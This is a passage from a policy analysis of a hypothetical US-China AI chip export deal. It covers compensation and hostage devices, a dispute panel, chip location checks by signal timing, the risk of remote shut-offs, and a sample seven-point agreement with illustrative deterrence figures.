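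### Compensation and hostages

Compensation could also reduce China's loss. BIS could issue a licence for the usual four years, and the government could contract to compensate the buyer if BIS revoked the licence for any reason except a breach of the ceiling. This is better than early delivery in one respect, because China would get nothing if it cheated.

The difference matters for deterrence. In the table, which uses the earlier invented figures for alarms, Washington also withdraws relief one year in ten for unrelated reasons. Compensation covers half of China's loss, and only in those unrelated cases.

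| Protection | China's loss after an unrelated withdrawal | China's loss after an alarm | Gain from cheating for a year that would make it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | About 12.5 |
| Early delivery | 10 | 10 | About 10.5 |
| Compensation | 10 | 20 | About 15 |

Early delivery and compensation both make the deal worth more to China, but early delivery also reduces the penalty for cheating. As a result, early delivery makes cheating slightly more tempting, while compensation makes it less tempting.

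Compensation is much harder to arrange. Federal officials generally cannot promise money that Congress has not appropriated. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) that the government could owe damages when a new law made it break its contracts with savings banks, but the case took years of litigation. A president would also struggle to defend paying Tencent several billion dollars when most Americans in one survey wanted to sell China no AI chips. Private insurance may be more realistic. Insurers already cover exporters against cancelled licences, and a Chinese buyer could ask Nvidia to take out such a policy and pass on the payout. But at a revocation risk of 22 percent a year, the annual premium would have to exceed 22 percent of the amount insured.

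The economist Oliver Williamson examined a related device in a 1983 article on using hostages to support exchange. A hostage is something valuable that one side puts at risk to show that it will keep its word, such as a cash deposit or an investment that becomes worthless if the deal ends. This creates a new danger, because whoever holds the hostage may invent a breach in order to keep it. A hostage therefore works best when it is worth a lot to its owner but little to its holder.

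Cash fails this test because everybody wants it. Nvidia's stock of H20s nearly passed, since the chip had few buyers outside China. But the prospect of losing that stock's value did not deter BIS from restricting the chip, because Nvidia bore the loss. A hostage posted by the United States works only if losing it would hurt the officials who decide, or at least a president who can overrule them.

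China could offer a hostage too, such as a large stock of dysprosium and terbium magnets stored in the United States. This might reassure Washington, but it would weaken China's leverage. Fear of a rare earth cut-off is among the few things that have pushed American officials to ease controls, and they would worry less about one with a year's supply of magnets at home.

### Who decides whether China has cheated

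Under the Iran law, the president judged compliance himself. A chip deal could instead have a panel judge this, with one member from each government and a third whom both accept. The panel would rule on the inspectors' evidence within a fixed time. Koremenos includes outside monitoring and dispute settlement among the features that show a serious commitment, and points out that monitoring helps even without formal penalties, because each side then knows when to respond in kind.

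Either government could ignore the panel's ruling. In 1996, the European Union went to the World Trade Organization to challenge American sanctions on foreign companies dealing with Cuba, and the United States refused to take part, citing national security. The two sides settled the next year through a political understanding. American officials would probably be at least as reluctant to let outsiders rule on AI chips. But the panel would issue a public finding, and defying it would do a government some damage. At present, an official can cite an ambiguous power reading and nobody can contradict him.

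The consequences of a ruling could be automatic. The Iran deal had an automatic mechanism for restoring UN sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in 2025. The United States had tried to trigger it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt. A chip deal should likewise reserve the trigger for a government that is still keeping its own commitments.

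Automatic rules that measure the wrong thing can stop sales even when China keeps to a deal. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has proposed approving chip exports only while American AI data centres have at least ten times China's computing power. Sales would stop below that ratio and restart above it. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the present ratio at between 9 and 12 to 1. Suppose America has 100 units of computing power, China has 10, and a deal caps China at 12. If China grows to 11 while slower construction brings America to only 105, the ratio drops to 9.5 and sales stop, although China is under its cap. A trigger that depends only on China's total would avoid this.

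They also warn that one error in a yearly intelligence estimate could cause a whole year of orders to be approved or blocked. A compute deal would partly solve this problem, because inspectors would count the chips.

### Location checks

Washington could also get evidence of a chip's location from the chip itself. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Hong Kong would show that the chip was not in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away.

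This would help against smuggling and show inspectors that the chips on China's declaration still exist. It would also partly answer an objection to the H200 rule, which relies on exporters' certifications. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, whom Khawam quotes, point out that chips can be redirected once they are inside China. A millisecond of delay corresponds to 100 kilometres, so timing cannot distinguish between two data centres in the same city. Because timing also provides no information about what a chip is computing, or about Huawei's chips, verifying the ceiling would still require inspectors to visit buildings in person.

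Beijing worries that chips that report their location could also be disabled remotely. Such a chip needs trusted code that its Chinese owner cannot alter, and an American company might use that code to install an update that disables the chip. Chinese regulators raised this concern about the H20 in 2025. Chatham House similarly warns American allies to be careful about entrusting their security to AI systems they do not control.

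A shut-off would let Washington disable chips already delivered, which would remove the main benefit of delivering them early. If losing the chips in use raised China's loss from a revocation to 30, the risk of revocation it could tolerate would fall to about 15 percent. Washington could respond to cheating much more effectively, but China might refuse the deal.

On paper, the deal could separate the two functions by requiring that location reports go to the inspectors and not to BIS, and by forbidding any remote shut-off. Chinese engineers would want to examine the chip's internal software to confirm that it has no remote shut-off, but Nvidia would be reluctant to show it to them. Even a full examination would cover only the current version, so they would have to check each update too. Beijing could reduce the danger by keeping the chips off outside networks, but then the chips could not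 respond to the location server.

### A sample agreement

These devices work better together. A sample agreement might combine them as follows, using H200s because the pending ban would rule out Blackwells for at least 18 or 24 months, depending on the version:

1. China declares its AI chips and its rented computing, accepts a ceiling for four years, and admits inspectors.
2. BIS issues one licence for 800,000 H200s, in quarterly batches of 50,000. Each batch follows a satisfactory inspection.
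3. Nvidia delivers the last two batches at the start, with spare parts, to a sealed warehouse in China. China may open it if Washington stops deliveries without a finding of breach.
4. Either government can take a suspected violation to a three-member panel, which has 60 days to rule. Deliveries pause in the meantime and resume automatically unless the panel finds a breach.
5. After such a finding China has 30 days to correct the breach, or the licence ends.
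6. Either government can leave for other reasons on 12 months' notice, during which deliveries and inspections continue.
7. Location reports go to the inspectors, and the chips have no remote shut-off.

Suppose a president signs this as an executive agreement in early 2027 and the first batch arrives in mid-April, about as early as the pending bills would allow. When a new president takes office on 20 January 2029, China will have received eight regular batches and the two in the warehouse, or 500,000 of the 800,000 chips. If he honours the notice period, four more batches arrive and China ends up with 700,000. If he ignores it, BIS can end the licence that afternoon, and China opens the warehouse and loses the remaining 300,000. That is a serious breach, but China would still have most of what it bargained for. Washington would lose its inspections and the ceiling, but the new president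 might think ending the sales was worth it, particularly if he had campaigned against them.

A hostile Congress could do more damage because it could act sooner. If it cancelled the licence in a defence bill that became law on 18 December 2027, China would have shown inspectors most of its data centres and would have 250,000 chips, from three regular batches and the warehouse. The president could veto the bill, and the arms-sales record suggests that he would usually win, but he might decide that he needed the rest of the bill more, as Ford did with the credit ceiling in 1975. A bigger warehouse would give China more protection, but Washington could lose more chips if Beijing broke the seals. Beijing could already take the 100,000 chips in storage in a night, and their computing power equals about 11 percent of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

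The agreement works best when a violation is disputed, as with the data centre that draws more power than its declared chips should need. Under the earlier arrangement, any such alarm ended the relief, and even if China complied, it faced a 10 percent chance of this every year. If the panel wrongly upheld one false alarm in five and correctly upheld three-quarters of the true ones, that risk would fall to 2 percent, and each of the other false alarms would only delay one batch by two months. The panel would also miss some real cheating, so only 60 percent of cheating years would end in revocation instead of 80 percent. Even so, the gain needed to make cheating worthwhile would rise from about 20 to about 27, if Washington does not withdraw for unrelated reasons, because China would have a more secure deal to lose.

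Those figures assume that the panel can get into the building. The agreement would have to count a refusal of access as a breach, or China could defeat any complaint by keeping inspectors out. Beijing would then worry that Washington might file complaints just to look inside sites that interested it. Arms control treaties have handled this by allowing each side a fixed number of short-notice inspections a year. China has hundreds of data centres, so the two governments would have to negotiate whether that number should be nearer five or fifty.
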